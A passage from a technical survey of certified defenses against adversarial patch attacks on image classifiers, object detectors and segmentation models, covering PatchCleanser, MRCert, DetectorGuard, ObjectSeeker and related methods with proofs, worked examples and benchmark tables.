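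Metzen and Yatsura found that the tighter rule typically raises the certified accuracy of the same network by about three points. On CIFAR-10, BagCert certified 60% of images against 5×5 patches.

### Dropping the blank parts in vision transformers

Derandomized smoothing with a convolutional network wastes most of its computation on blank pixels. A vision transformer can leave out the tokens for completely blank squares. The remaining tokens still include their positions, so the network can use the band's location. Smoothed vision transformers introduced this change.

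A 224×224 image divided into 16-pixel squares has 196 tokens in 14 columns. A 25-pixel band touches two or three columns, which leaves 28 or 42 tokens. Attention calculates a weight for every pair of tokens, so 42 tokens require 1,764 weights instead of 38,416, a reduction of more than 95%.

The certificate stays the same because it depends only on how many bands a patch can touch. Certified accuracy improves when the transformer classifies the bands more accurately, because the winning class's lead grows. *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) says smoothed transformers have significantly better certified robustness and need less computation, without a substantial loss of clean accuracy. In *MRCert*, however, Zhou and colleagues describe lower clean accuracy as a continuing weakness of smoothing.

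ViP, a 2022 method, starts with a masked autoencoder, a transformer trained to reconstruct images from a small share of their tokens. This training suits the task because each vote is also based on a few visible tokens.

*CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024) combines two certified recovery methods and compares their results. The voting method, VOT, also drops the tokens of removed regions. With a vision transformer, CrossCert guaranteed the right label without a false alarm for up to 44.68% of ImageNet images. Both methods must certify the same label for this guarantee, so each method alone certifies at least as many images.

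### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Xiang and colleagues compared the earlier methods on ImageNet. The table shows the percentage of images that each method both labels correctly and certifies against one square patch anywhere in the image. PatchGuard appears twice because its robust masking also works with votes from bands.

| Defense | 1% patch | 2% patch | 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | 13.4 | 7.1 | 3.1 |
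| Derandomized smoothing | 17.7 | 14.0 | 11.2 |
| PatchGuard with bands | 19.7 | 15.7 | 12.5 |
| PatchGuard with 17-pixel fields | 32.3 | 26.0 | 19.7 |

PatchGuard's advantage over Clipped BagNet comes from both robust masking and training. Xiang and colleagues trained PatchGuard's network with the certificate in mind, while Clipped BagNet used ordinary training. The comparison between the two methods that use bands better isolates the effect of masking, and there the gain was only 1.3 to 2.0 points.

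The ranking also depends on the images. On CIFAR-10 with 2.4% patches, PatchGuard certified 57.7% of images with bands and 47.3% with BagNet, a gap that Xiang and colleagues attribute to the images' low resolution. A defender should therefore compare both kinds of vote on images from the site where the classifier will be used.

ImageNet is difficult for these methods because it has 1,000 classes, many of them similar. A small region may show fur without revealing the breed of dog. On ImageNette, PatchGuard with BagNet certified 83.0% of images even against patches covering 3% of the image. On ImageNet itself, with 1% patches, it could guarantee that the correct label stayed first for 32.3% of images and in the top five for 54.8%. Voting on small regions may therefore suit a system that distinguishes a few very different objects.

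Finer distinctions require each prediction to use more of the image. In Lyu and colleagues' comparison, defenses that hide only a small part of the image at a time certified at least 50% of ImageNet images at all three patch sizes.

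## Certifying a classifier by masking the image

Masking defenses show the classifier most of the image rather than small views of it, and hide only a region somewhat larger than the patch. If that region contains the whole patch, the attacker cannot influence the prediction. The defender does not know where the patch is, so the defense has to try many mask positions and then decide which predictions to trust.

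### Minority Reports

McCoyd, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Minority Reports Defense*, presented an early defense of this kind, which raises an alarm instead of correcting the label. For 28×28-pixel images of digits and patches of up to 5×5 pixels, its simplest version works as follows:

1. Slide a 7×7 grey square across the image one pixel at a time, and classify the image at each of the 22×22 positions.
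2. Examine every 3×3 block of neighbouring positions. If all nine predictions agree, the block votes for that label. Otherwise it abstains.
3. If all the votes are for one label, return it. If two or more labels receive votes, raise an alarm.

The grey square is two pixels wider than the patch, so wherever the patch is, nine neighbouring positions of the square hide it completely. Suppose every block votes for "7" on the clean image. After an attack, at least one block still votes for "7", because the attacker cannot affect any of that block's nine predictions. If the patch makes another block vote for "2", the defense raises an alarm. If no block votes for another label, the defense returns "7".

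The proof requires every block to vote for the right label on the clean image. If one block abstains, an attacker could place the patch there and might turn all the other votes to the same wrong label, which would raise no alarm.

The full version averages the classifier's confidence over each block, leaving out the lowest of the nine values, and counts a vote only if the average reaches a threshold. A higher threshold produces more abstentions, which means fewer false alarms but also fewer certified images. On CIFAR-10 with 5×5 patches, one setting had 92.4% clean accuracy and certified 43.8% of images, while another had 78.8% clean accuracy and certified 77.6%. McCoyd and colleagues trained the classifier on images with a random square hidden, and found the defense extremely ineffective without this training.

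An attacker can still disable the system by triggering alarms on purpose. Xiang and colleagues note that this is a serious problem for a vehicle with no human driver to take over. They designed PatchCleanser to return the right label even when a patch is present.

### Building the set of masks

PatchCleanser needs a covering mask set, in which at least one mask hides any allowed patch completely. Using a mask for every pixel position would take too long, so the masks are farther apart and correspondingly larger. For an image n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k masks in each direction, the formulas are

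s = ⌈(n − p + 1) / k⌉

m = p + s − 1

where s is the distance between neighbouring masks, m is their width, and the brackets mean rounding up. If a patch starts up to s − 1 pixels after the left edge of a mask, it still ends inside that mask. If it starts s pixels after the edge, the next mask covers it.

For a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image with six mask positions in each direction, the stride s is 193/6 rounded up, or 33, and the mask width m is 32 + 33 − 1 = 64. The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160. The last starts at 160 instead of 165 so that it ends at the edge of the image. A patch covering pixels 50 to 81, for example, lies inside the mask covering pixels 33 to 96. Combining the six horizontal and six vertical positions gives 36 masks.

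The defense also uses pairs of masks. The 36 masks form 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 pairs of different masks. Pairing each mask with itself, which is the same as using it alone, adds 36 more, for a total of 666 combinations.

Using fewer masks makes the defense faster, but each mask hides more of the image. With two in each direction, the formula gives four masks that are each 128 pixels wide, and two side by side hide 57% of the image. In tests on 5,000 ImageNet images with a vision transformer, certified accuracy was 44.3% with the smallest mask set and 62.2% with 36 masks.

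### Two rounds of masking

PatchCleanser uses the masks to choose a label as follows:

1. Classify the image under each of the 36 masks.
2. If all 36 predictions agree, return that label.
3. Otherwise, find the most common label and the masks that gave any other label.
4. Keep one of these disagreeing masks in place, add each of the 36 masks in turn, and classify the image again. If the label never changes, return it.
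5. Repeat this for the other disagreeing masks. If none of them keeps its label throughout, return the most common label from the first round.

Suppose a patch on a photograph of a dog is meant to make the classifier predict "cat". In the first round, the classifier predicts "cat" under 34 masks, "fox" under one and "dog" under one. The mask that yields "fox" leaves the patch visible, so adding the mask that covers the patch changes the label to "dog", and PatchCleanser rejects "fox". The mask that yields "dog" already covers the patch, and adding any second mask leaves the label unchanged. PatchCleanser therefore returns "dog", although 34 of the 36 first-round predictions were "cat".

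### Why agreement under every pair of masks guarantees recovery

To certify a labelled clean image, PatchCleanser checks that

f(x ⊙ m₀ ⊙ m₁) = y for all m₀ and m₁ in M

where f is the classifier, x is the image, y is its correct label and M is the set of masks. Each mask is an array with 0 in the hidden region and 1 elsewhere. The condition means that the classifier must give the right label for all 666 combinations.

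Suppose an image meets this condition and an attacker then adds a patch. At least one mask, C, covers the patch completely. With C in place, the patched and clean images are identical, so the prediction is y whether the defense uses C alone or with any other mask. PatchCleanser can return a label in three ways, and none of them can produce a wrong one:

- **All masks agree in the first round.** Mask C gives y, so they must all agree on y.
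- **A disagreeing mask keeps its label in the second round.** The defense adds every mask to it, including C, which makes the prediction y. A mask with a wrong label would therefore change its label and fail.
- **The defense returns the most common label.** If this label were wrong, C would be one of the disagreeing masks. It would keep the label y in the second round, and the defense would already have returned y.

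The proof makes no assumption about the network's structure or the patch's pixels, so PatchCleanser can use any classifier. As with voting, an image that fails the check may still be safe.

Being able to use a strong classifier increased certified accuracy. On ImageNet with patches covering 1%, 2% and 3% of the image, PatchCleanser with a vision transformer certified 66.4%, 62.1% and 59.0% of images. That is two to three times as many as PatchGuard, the best earlier method in the same comparison.

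The second round can be slow when many masks disagree, because the defense may have to classify nearly all the pairs. Xiang and colleagues describe an alternative, challenger masking, in which the defense applies two masks with different labels together, keeps the one whose label matches the result, and discards the other. On a certified image, the defense never discards mask C, because any pair that includes it gives y. The number of predictions grows in proportion to the number of masks instead of its square. Certified accuracy stays the same, but clean accuracy is slightly lower.

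*PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends PatchCleanser to classifiers that assign several labels to one image.

### Training on the masks that cause the most errors

A certificate requires 666 correct answers, so errors at a few difficult mask positions can prevent certification. Xiang and colleagues train the classifier with Cutout, which hides random parts of each image, in this case two 128×128 squares.

Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, noticed that classifiers trained this way still failed on some images in which much of the object was visible. Their method, Greedy Cutout, searches for harmful masks during training:

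1. Apply each of the 36 masks to a training image and keep the one that causes the highest loss.
2. Leave it in place, try the other 35 masks, and keep the pair with the highest loss.
3. Train the classifier on the image with both masks.

The search takes 71 passes through the network instead of 666, though it may miss the worst pair. A faster version first tries nine larger masks, then only the four smaller ones that together cover the most harmful large mask. It needs 13 passes per round, or 26 for both rounds.

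The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet with Cutout and with the faster version of Greedy Cutout, using 36 masks for certification.

| Classifier and training | 1% patch | 2% patch | 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, Cutout | 59.2 | 54.3 | 50.9 |
| ResNet, Greedy Cutout | 63.9 | 58.9 | 56.6 |
| Vision transformer, Cutout | 65.2 | 61.2 | 58.1 |
| Vision transformer, Greedy Cutout | 65.6 | 63.1 | 62.3 |

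The vision transformer gained 0.4 points against the smallest patches and 4.2 points against the largest, where the masks hide more of the image. Its clean accuracy fell by 1.1 to 1.4 points.

The improvement came from choosing difficult masks. When Saha and colleagues trained the vision transformer on random pairs of the masks used for certification, it certified 58.3% of images against 3% patches, almost the same as with Cutout. Searching exhaustively for the worst pair added little. A ResNet trained this way on CIFAR-10 certified 85.1% of images, compared with 84.3% for the faster version of Greedy Cutout.

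### When a mask hides the digits on a traffic sign

The tests by Saxena and colleagues described earlier included two classifiers without this kind of training, a small convolutional network and ResNet-50. With either one, PatchCleanser certified less than 5% of German traffic signs, because masks over the centre hid the digits or symbol.

A single wrong answer on any of the 666 mask combinations prevents certification, and the four central masks appear in 138 of them. The image therefore fails even though the classifier reads the unmasked sign correctly and most other masks are harmless.

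Saxena and colleagues then trained both networks on images partly covered by pairs of the defense's own masks. Half the time, they drew one mask of the pair from the 16 nearest the centre. This training raised certified accuracy to 53.5% for the small network and 60.0% for ResNet-50. The defense lowered clean accuracy only from 93.8% to 93.2% for the small network and from 96.1% to 93.7% for ResNet-50. Evidently, the visible parts of a masked sign often contained enough information to identify the sign, but the normally trained networks had not learned to use them.

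Training also determined whether the defense helped against actual patches. An attack lowered the normally trained ResNet-50 to 76.6% accuracy, and adding PatchCleanser lowered it further, to 74.6%, because the classifier made so many mistakes on masked signs. When the network was trained on masked images, PatchCleanser reached 85.7%. The patches targeted the undefended classifier, so an adaptive attack could lower accuracy further, but not below the certified 60.0% on these images.

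Saxena and colleagues used only 2,000 of the 12,630 test images, trained each network once per method and tested only digital patches. They compared their method with ordinary training rather than with Cutout, which PatchCleanser normally uses, so some of the gain might have come from Cutout alone. On photographs of house numbers, where classification also depends on digits, Saha and colleagues certified 67.5% of images with a vision transformer trained with Cutout and 76.8% with Greedy Cutout. A defender working with signs or labels should try both methods before concluding that masking is unsuitable.

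### Masking features instead of pixels

PatchCleanser runs the entire network again for every masked image. *PatchCURE* (2023) reduces this work by applying the same two rounds of masking to an internal feature map. The early layers process the image once, and only the later layers run again for each mask.

As in PatchGuard, the early layers need small receptive fields so that a mask can cover every feature the patch affects. The later layers can have large receptive fields because they process the features only after masking. The proof is the same as PatchCleanser's, with features in place of pixels.

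The designer can choose where in the network to apply the masks. Applying them later saves more computation, but more of the network must then use small receptive fields, which can reduce accuracy. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, the share of ImageNet images that PatchCURE certified against 32-pixel patches was about nine percentage points lower than PatchCleanser's share in a separate experiment, and its clean accuracy was 2.5 points lower.

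### Can one round of masks recover the label?

Lyu and colleagues propose avoiding the second round altogether. Their defense, CertMask, arranges its masks so that each possible patch lies under at least k of them, usually six. It then applies this rule:

1. If all predictions agree, return that label.
2. If they disagree and one label appears exactly k times, return that label.
3. Otherwise, return the most common label.

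The rule assumes that the classifier gives the right label under the six masks that cover the patch and the attacker's label under the others. Lyu and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 75.5% on ImageNet with a vision transformer and patches covering 2% of the image, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser.

The paper's four theorems establish when a mask covers a patch and how many masks it takes to cover every possible patch k times. None proves that the rule returns the right label. The main text and appendices give neither a further condition on the predictions nor a procedure for deciding whether an image is certified.

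An example that is not in the paper shows why a further condition is necessary. Suppose there are 54 masks and six of them cover a patch on a photograph of a dog. With those six, the classifier outputs "dog". The other 48 leave at least part of the patch visible, so in the worst case the attacker can choose the classifier's output for each of them.

| Predictions under the 54 masks | Label returned |
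|---|---|
| 6 dog, 48 cat | Dog |
| 48 dog, 6 cat | Cat |
| 7 dog, 47 cat | Cat |

In the second row, the attacker changes only six predictions, and "cat" becomes the only label that appears exactly six times. The third row could even happen by accident, because a seventh mask that hides most of the patch may let the classifier recognise the dog again. The defense would then fall back on the most common label.

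Changing the number in the rule would not solve the problem. Suppose the classifier answers "dog" whenever the mask is on the left of an image and "cat" whenever it is on the right. The photograph could show a dog with a patch on the left or a cat with a patch on the right, because the classifier is right when the mask covers the patch and the attacker controls its answer otherwise. A rule that uses only these labels gives the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them. PatchCleanser can separate the two cases by adding a second mask. If the photograph shows a dog and the first mask covers the patch, the label stays "dog" wherever the second mask goes. If the first mask misses the patch, the label changes from "cat" when the second mask covers the patch.

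This reasoning assumes that the attacker can choose the label under every mask that leaves part of the patch visible. A real patch may not give the attacker that much control, but a certificate has to cover that case unless a proof rules it out.

CertMask's results may measure something weaker than recovery. With 3% patches, certified accuracy was 78.6% when at least one mask covered each patch, and it was still 78.6% when Lyu and colleagues repeated the same masks six times, which adds no information. These figures could be the share of images that the classifier gets right under each mask on its own, which would be enough to certify an alarm but not to recover the label. Xiang and colleagues' version of Minority Reports, which only raises alarms, certified up to 74.3% of ImageNet images against 2% patches, close to CertMask's 75.5%.

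The saving in computation is also doubtful, because for 2% patches CertMask's formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks, more than PatchCleanser's 666 combinations. Unless the code applies a condition that the paper leaves out, defenders should not treat CertMask's figures as guarantees of recovery.

### Why one round is enough for an alarm

A defense that only raises alarms does not have to decide which label is right. It can classify the image without a mask and then under each mask, and raise an alarm if any masked prediction differs from the unmasked one. It certifies a labelled image if every masked prediction is right. If a patch later makes the unmasked prediction wrong, the classifier still predicts the right label under the mask that covers the patch, and the difference triggers the alarm.

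*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* compares several versions of this rule and introduces a new one, HiCert. In the table, τ is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1.

| Defense | Raises an alarm if | Certifies an image if |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | Any masked prediction differs from the unmasked one | Every masked prediction is right |
| PatchGuard++ | Any masked prediction differs and has confidence above τ | Every masked prediction is right and has confidence above τ |
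| PatchCensor | Any masked prediction differs from the unmasked one | Every masked prediction matches the unmasked one |
| HiCert | Any masked prediction differs, or matches with confidence below τ | Every wrong masked prediction has confidence below τ |

PatchGuard++ ignores low-confidence disagreements, which reduces false alarms but makes certification harder. PatchCensor can certify an image without the correct label, but it guarantees only that a change of label will raise an alarm. If the classifier misclassifies a clean sign, an attacker could add a patch that keeps the wrong label without raising an alarm.

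The basic rule cannot certify an image if even one mask leads to a wrong label. Suppose the classifier labels a 50 km/h sign as "100" under some masks. An attacker can place the patch where one of those masks will cover it, then try to make the classifier label the unmasked image and all the other masked images "100" as well. If this succeeds, all the predictions agree and the basic rule raises no alarm.

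HiCert catches this attack if the original mistakes had low confidence. Suppose the classifier predicts "100" with a confidence of 0.6 when the mask covers the patch. The mask hides all the attacker's pixels, so the attacker cannot raise this confidence. If τ is 0.8, the low confidence triggers an alarm. If the attacker instead makes the classifier predict a third label for the unmasked image, HiCert raises the alarm because the predictions differ.

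ViP, which uses the same basic rule as PatchCensor, had a certified accuracy 9.1 points below its clean accuracy on ImageNet with 2% patches. HiCert reduced the gap to 0.1 points and can also certify images that the classifier gets wrong, which the basic rule almost never can. In one check, only 1 of 8,751 misclassified ImageNet images was classified correctly under every mask.

However, HiCert raises an alarm on all the additional images it certifies, even when they contain no patch. If the classifier labels the clean sign "50", a mask that changes the label to "100" counts as a disagreement. If the classifier mislabels the clean sign, HiCert's guarantee requires an alarm for that too. HiCert therefore lets fewer harmful patches go unnoticed, but it does not increase the number of images a system can process without human review. A higher threshold certifies more images but also causes more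 false alarms, and at τ = 1 HiCert raises an alarm on every image.

### Certifying images that may already contain a patch

PatchCleanser's certified accuracy is measured on clean test images with known labels. A figure of 62.1% estimates how often the defense will withstand any allowed patch on similar images. An operator cannot use it to determine whether the current camera image is one of those cases, and Xiang and colleagues do not claim to guarantee individual images after deployment.

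An operator could try running the check on each new image, using the classifier's prediction for the unmasked image in place of the unknown correct label. If the prediction stayed the same under all 666 mask combinations, the reasoning used for votes over bands would also apply, and PatchCleanser would return the same label for the clean scene.

This check fails once a patch has fooled the underlying classifier on an image that was certified when clean, as the proof by Zhou and colleagues mentioned earlier implies. Suppose a patch changes the unmasked prediction from "dog" to "cat". The classifier still predicts "dog" when a mask covers the patch, so the predictions across all mask combinations can't all be "cat". PatchCleanser still returns "dog", but it can't certify that answer. Preparing the defense for two patches doesn't help, because the check still compares every masked prediction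 with the unmasked one.

MRCert, Zhou and colleagues' own defense, uses different conditions for clean and patched images. It chooses a label as follows:

1. If the predictions under all pairs of masks match the unmasked one, return that label.
2. Otherwise, look for a single mask whose label stays the same when any two more masks are added. If there is one, return its label.
3. Otherwise, look for a pair of different masks whose label stays the same when any two more masks are added. If there is one, return its label.
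4. If none of these conditions holds, return the unmasked prediction.

MRCert then checks whether it can certify the label. If the label came from step 1, the prediction under every combination of three masks must match the unmasked prediction. If it came from step 2, at least one mask's label must stay the same when any three more masks are added. MRCert does not certify labels from the last two steps.

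The extra masks are necessary because the certificate has to cover every image that differs from the new image by one patch. If the new image already contains a patch, some of these images contain two. Suppose the classifier outputs "dog" with mask A, even after any three more masks are added. If an attacker adds another patch, some mask B covers it. The classifier then outputs "dog" with masks A and B, even after any two more masks are added.

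MRCert must therefore return "dog" for the new image too. Step 1 requires agreement under all pairs, including A and B. A label from step 2 or 3 must stay the same when A and B are added, so it can only be "dog". MRCert never reaches step 4, because A and B meet the condition in step 3. If A covers both patches, A alone meets the condition in step 2.

Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet images with digital 16-pixel patches. The classifier labelled only 14.6% of the patched images correctly. MRCert returned the right label with a certificate for 35.1% of the images the classifier got wrong, or about 150. PatchCURE certified none of them, as the proof requires, although it often still returned the right label. With 32-pixel patches, MRCert's figure was 24.8%. On ImageNette, it was 88.1% for the smaller patches and 80.2% for the larger ones.

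These certificates come with some loss of robustness. MRCert certified 57.8% of clean ImageNet images against 16-pixel patches and 39.5% against 32-pixel patches, about 6 and 14 points less than PatchCURE. The two defenses had almost the same clean accuracy. On patched images, MRCert returned the right label 62.4% of the time with the smaller patches and 49.0% with the larger ones, compared with 67.6% and 62.2% for PatchCURE.

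A defender can estimate before deployment how often MRCert will certify patched images. If a clean image keeps its label under every combination of four masks, MRCert can certify both the clean image and any version of it with one allowed patch. This is the strict condition described earlier for two patches, and 38.7% of ImageNet images met it at a patch size of 16 pixels. Voting over small views can provide the same guarantee. CrossCert's voting method did so for 30.5% of images, but its clean accuracy was 71.4%, about ten points below MRCert's.

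An operator could let the system act on certified answers and send the rest to a person or a second sensor. A certificate shows that a patch within the size limit has not changed the system's answer, but that answer may still be wrong. If the system would misread an unpatched 50 km/h sign as 100, MRCert could certify "100" for the same sign with a patch on it.

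## Certifying an object detector

A classifier's certificate protects a single label, but a detector returns a variable number of boxes, each with a position, a label and a score. *LipSSD* (2026) points out that confidence thresholds and non-maximum suppression then determine which boxes remain.

The designer of a certified object detector has to choose which property to prove: that the detector never misses a pedestrian, that it gives the right label, that the box fits closely, or that it reports no object that isn't there. DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, the two main certified defenses for detectors, both guard against missed objects.

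### DetectorGuard

One approach would be to slide a certified classifier over the image and report an object wherever it finds one. DetectorGuard's classifier makes 1,681 predictions per 416×416 image, so an error rate of just 1% would give about 17 wrong predictions per image. *DetectorGuard* therefore leaves the boxes to an ordinary detector and uses the classifier only to check for missing ones:

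1. Run the ordinary detector.
2. Compute a 48×48 grid of features with a version of BagNet that has 33-pixel receptive fields. A 32-pixel patch can affect at most 8×8 of these features.
3. Slide an 8×8 window over the grid and classify each window as an object class or background, treating negative scores as zero.
4. Add up the window scores at each grid position, and mark the positions where the highest object score exceeds a threshold.
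5. Erase the marks inside every box from the ordinary detector.
6. Raise an alarm if a dense cluster of marks remains. Otherwise, return the detector's boxes.

If the detector reports an object where the classifier finds only background, DetectorGuard keeps the detector's output. The classifier can therefore miss many objects without affecting the results on clean images. With YOLOv4, clean AP fell by less than one point on each of three datasets, and DetectorGuard raised false alarms on 1.6% to 4.0% of clean images.

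To certify an object in a labelled test image, the proof checks every allowed patch position. For each one, it sets every score the patch can reach to zero, which is the most a hiding attack can achieve, and recomputes the marks. If a cluster remains inside the object's box at every position, a patch that hides the object will trigger an alarm.

### ObjectSeeker

*ObjectSeeker* needs no certified classifier and raises no alarms. It tries to find the object again in masked copies of the image:

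1. Place 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines evenly across the image. Blank out one side of each line, then the other, to make 120 masked copies.
2. Run an ordinary detector on the original image and on every copy.
3. Discard a box from a copy if a box with the same label in the original covers more than 60% of it.
4. Group the remaining boxes that largely overlap, and merge each group into one region that covers them all.
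5. Return the merged boxes together with those from the original.

On a clean image, the third step removes most duplicates. Average precision (AP) on clean images fell by 0.1 to 1.4 points in tests with two detectors and three datasets.

A small example shows how the certificate works. Suppose a 400×400 image has only three vertical and three horizontal lines, at 100, 200 and 300 pixels from the left and top edges. A pedestrian's box runs from 180 to 260 pixels across and from 120 to 360 pixels down. A 40-pixel square patch on the chest runs from 205 to 245 across and from 150 to 190 down. Six of the 12 masked copies hide the whole patch:

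| Blanked area | Visible part of the pedestrian |
|---|---|
| Right of 100 | None |
| Right of 200 | A strip 20 pixels wide |
| Left of 300 | None |
| Below 100 | None |
| Above 200 | The lower 160 pixels |
| Above 300 | The lower 60 pixels |

Suppose the detector finds a person in the fifth copy and draws an 80×160-pixel box around the visible part. The attacker cannot change this box because the copy contains no patch pixels. If the patch hides the person in the original image, the box remains after the third step and appears in the output, possibly merged with other boxes.

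The attacker could instead make the detector report a different "person" box in the original image, so that the defense discards the box from the copy. The new box would have to cover more than 60% of the discarded box, which means more than 7,680 pixels, or 40% of the pedestrian's full box. In both cases, the output therefore includes a "person" box over part of the pedestrian.

The general condition is

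(τ·|b| − |b \ g|) / |g| > T

where b is the box found in the copy, g is the object's true box, |b \ g| is the area of b outside g, and τ is the 60% limit. T is the share of the object that the final box must cover. The main results use T = 0, so any overlap is enough.

ObjectSeeker certifies the pedestrian only if a suitable copy exists for every allowed patch position. If the patch runs from 180 to 220 pixels in both directions, the two middle lines cross it. Only one copy then hides the patch and still shows part of the pedestrian, and it shows just the lowest 60 pixels, which may not be enough for the detector. With 30 lines in each direction, one line passes 221 pixels down, just below the patch, so a copy can hide the patch and still show 139 pixels of the pedestrian.

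### What the certificates leave open

DetectorGuard guarantees either a box over at least part of a certified object or an alarm. The guarantee doesn't cover the label, so a detector can label a pedestrian as a bicycle and still satisfy it. An attacker can also trigger alarms, because the defense doesn't limit how high a patch can push the scores. ObjectSeeker guarantees a correctly labeled box over part of a certified object.

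Neither defense guarantees an accurate box. ObjectSeeker's merging step can only enlarge boxes, and a box around the entire image would satisfy its main guarantee. A variant for distant patches can certify an IoU above 0.5 with the true box. With the detector YOLOR, it did so for 48.3% of objects in VOC, a collection of everyday photographs with 20 object classes, and for 37.8% in COCO.

Neither guarantee covers false objects, either. DetectorGuard keeps any box that the ordinary detector reports, and ObjectSeeker may output a false box even if it appears in only one of its 120 copies. *DetectorGuard* suggests reclassifying the contents of each reported box with a robust classifier, but only as an empirical defense without a proof.

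### Patches on, near and far from the object

Certified recall is the share of real objects in a test set for which the guarantee holds. It depends strongly on where the attacker can place the patch. *ObjectSeeker* counts a patch as on the object if it overlaps the object's box, and as far away if the gap between them exceeds 10% of the image's width and height. All other patches count as near.

The table shows certified recall in percent against one square patch covering 1% of the image, with YOLOR as the ordinary detector. The detector's confidence threshold was set so that it found 80% of objects in clean images from VOC and KITTI (road scenes) and 60% in clean images from COCO.

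| Images | Patch position | DetectorGuard | ObjectSeeker, any label | ObjectSeeker, right label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | Far | 32.7 | 61.9 | 58.9 |
| VOC | Near | 25.1 | 49.8 | 46.7 |
| VOC | On the object | 12.0 | 21.5 | 18.0 |
| COCO | Far | 13.7 | 44.6 | 41.5 |
| COCO | Near | 8.0 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| COCO | On the object | 3.0 | 18.1 | 15.5 |
| KITTI | Far | 24.2 | 82.6 | 82.3 |
| KITTI | Near | 8.3 | 49.0 | 48.9 |
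| KITTI | On the object | 0.7 | 10.3 | 10.3 |

ObjectSeeker's certified recall on KITTI for distant patches exceeds the clean recall of 80% because certification requires only that the detected box overlap the object, while clean recall requires an IoU above 0.5.

Certified recall against patches in any position equals the figure for patches on the object, which is the lowest. That figure is therefore the relevant one for a defender who cannot keep attackers from putting a sticker on a sign or holding a print in front of the body. It is so low partly because a patch can completely cover a small object. In COCO, 47.2% of objects are smaller than the patch.

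Certified recall for patches on the object also depends heavily on how much of the object the final box must cover. On VOC, ObjectSeeker's certified recall for these patches was 18.0% when any overlap counted, but about 4% when averaged over all the coverage requirements tested. For distant patches, the average was 34.5%.

Patch size and shape matter less for ObjectSeeker. Enlarging the patch from 1% to 10% of the image barely changed certified recall for patches near the object or far from it, but lowered it for patches on the object. Certified recall for patches on the object stayed between 16.8% and 21.3% against rectangles covering 1% of the image, with aspect ratios up to 16 to 1.

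ObjectSeeker's higher recall requires much more computation. DetectorGuard takes about twice as long as an ordinary detector and certifies more objects than ObjectSeeker when running time is limited to less than about 20 times that of an ordinary detector.

### Several patches

ObjectSeeker has to apply its masks in pairs to cover two patches. A test on 200 VOC images used pairs from 40 masks against two patches that each took up 0.5% of the image. Certified recall was 51.7% for patches far from the object, 24.6% for patches near it and 5.1% for patches on it. The test checked only 1 in 2,500 pairs of patch positions, so the true figures may be lower.

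Zheng and colleagues instead measured how well defenses withstood one, two and three actual patches made with the T-SEA attack. The table gives average precision (AP) for detecting people, rounded to one decimal place and ordered by the one-patch result on YOLOv3. It has no three-patch results for the certified defenses.

| Defense | YOLOv3: 1 | 2 | 3 | Faster R-CNN: 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
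| NutNet | 87.4 | 84.0 | 82.1 | 86.1 | 83.6 | 81.4 |
| NAPGuard | 87.4 | 85.2 | 83.1 | 85.9 | 84.1 | 81.4 |
| PAD | 86.6 | 80.2 | 81.3 | 84.7 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| Local Gradient Smoothing | 78.4 | 74.8 | 72.6 | 74.2 | 71.5 | 67.3 |
| Z-Mask | 77.5 | 75.4 | 71.3 | 69.3 | 64.4 | 62.2 |
| Adversarial YOLO | 71.1 | 67.4 | 63.8 | 73.1 | 69.3 | 65.7 |
| DIFFender | 69.4 | 67.2 | 68.0 | 68.3 | 66.2 | 65.7 |
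| ObjectSeeker (certified) | 69.2 | 68.9 | – | 71.5 | 71.0 | – |
| DetectorGuard (certified) | 68.5 | 68.3 | – | 70.6 | 70.0 | – |
| Jedi | 68.4 | 64.2 | 62.4 | 69.6 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| Segment and Complete | 61.9 | 58.5 | 57.3 | 67.4 | 65.6 | 61.4 |
| None | 32.2 | 29.8 | 27.1 | 43.7 | 41.0 | 36.5 |

With one patch on YOLOv3, the empirical defense NutNet scored 87.42, compared with 69.16 for ObjectSeeker and 68.50 for DetectorGuard, which are both certified. Adding a second patch lowered the certified defenses' scores by at most 0.6 points and the empirical defenses' scores by about 2 to 6.

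AP is a poor measure of what the certified defenses guarantee, because it counts a detection as correct only if its box has an IoU above 0.5. In the pedestrian example, the box around the lower 160 pixels has an IoU of 0.67 and counts as correct. In a copy showing only the top 80 pixels, a box around them would have an IoU of 0.33 and count as an error, even though the system detected the person. DetectorGuard never adds a missing box, so its score probably depends on how the test treated alarms.

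NutNet scored 87.42 against patches designed without taking it into account, so an adaptive patch could lower that score. ObjectSeeker's certified recall of 18.0% on VOC is a guaranteed minimum, because no single square patch covering 1% of the image can hide the objects counted in that figure.

A defender can combine the two approaches, because ObjectSeeker works with any detector, including one with NutNet in front of it. The proof would still hold, but the defender would have to measure certified recall again, since NutNet may mask useful parts of the object in some copies.

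### Certifying a label for every pixel

Semantic segmentation requires a label for every pixel, even those hidden by a mask. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) therefore presents Demasked Smoothing, which inpaints each masked copy of the image before an ordinary segmentation model labels it. The method offers two kinds of guarantee.

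For certified detection, each mask hides one strip of the image, and at least one strip covers the whole patch. The defense inpaints the hidden strip in each masked copy and raises an alarm for every pixel whose label changes in any copy.

For certified recovery, each copy shows only some columns of the image, and each column appears in just one copy. The columns are as wide as the patch, so the patch can touch at most two of them and affect at most two copies. With five copies, a pixel that gets the same label in every copy of the clean image keeps at least three of those five votes under attack.

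On ADE20K, a scene dataset with 150 classes, Yatsura and colleagues certified 63% of pixels for detection against a patch covering 1% of the image, and 46% for recovery against a patch covering 0.5%.

### Certification work from 2025 and 2026

DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker are still the usual reference points for certified object detection under patch attack. They were the only certified defenses that Zheng and colleagues tested in 2025, and *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) also presents ObjectSeeker as a certified defense against hiding attacks.

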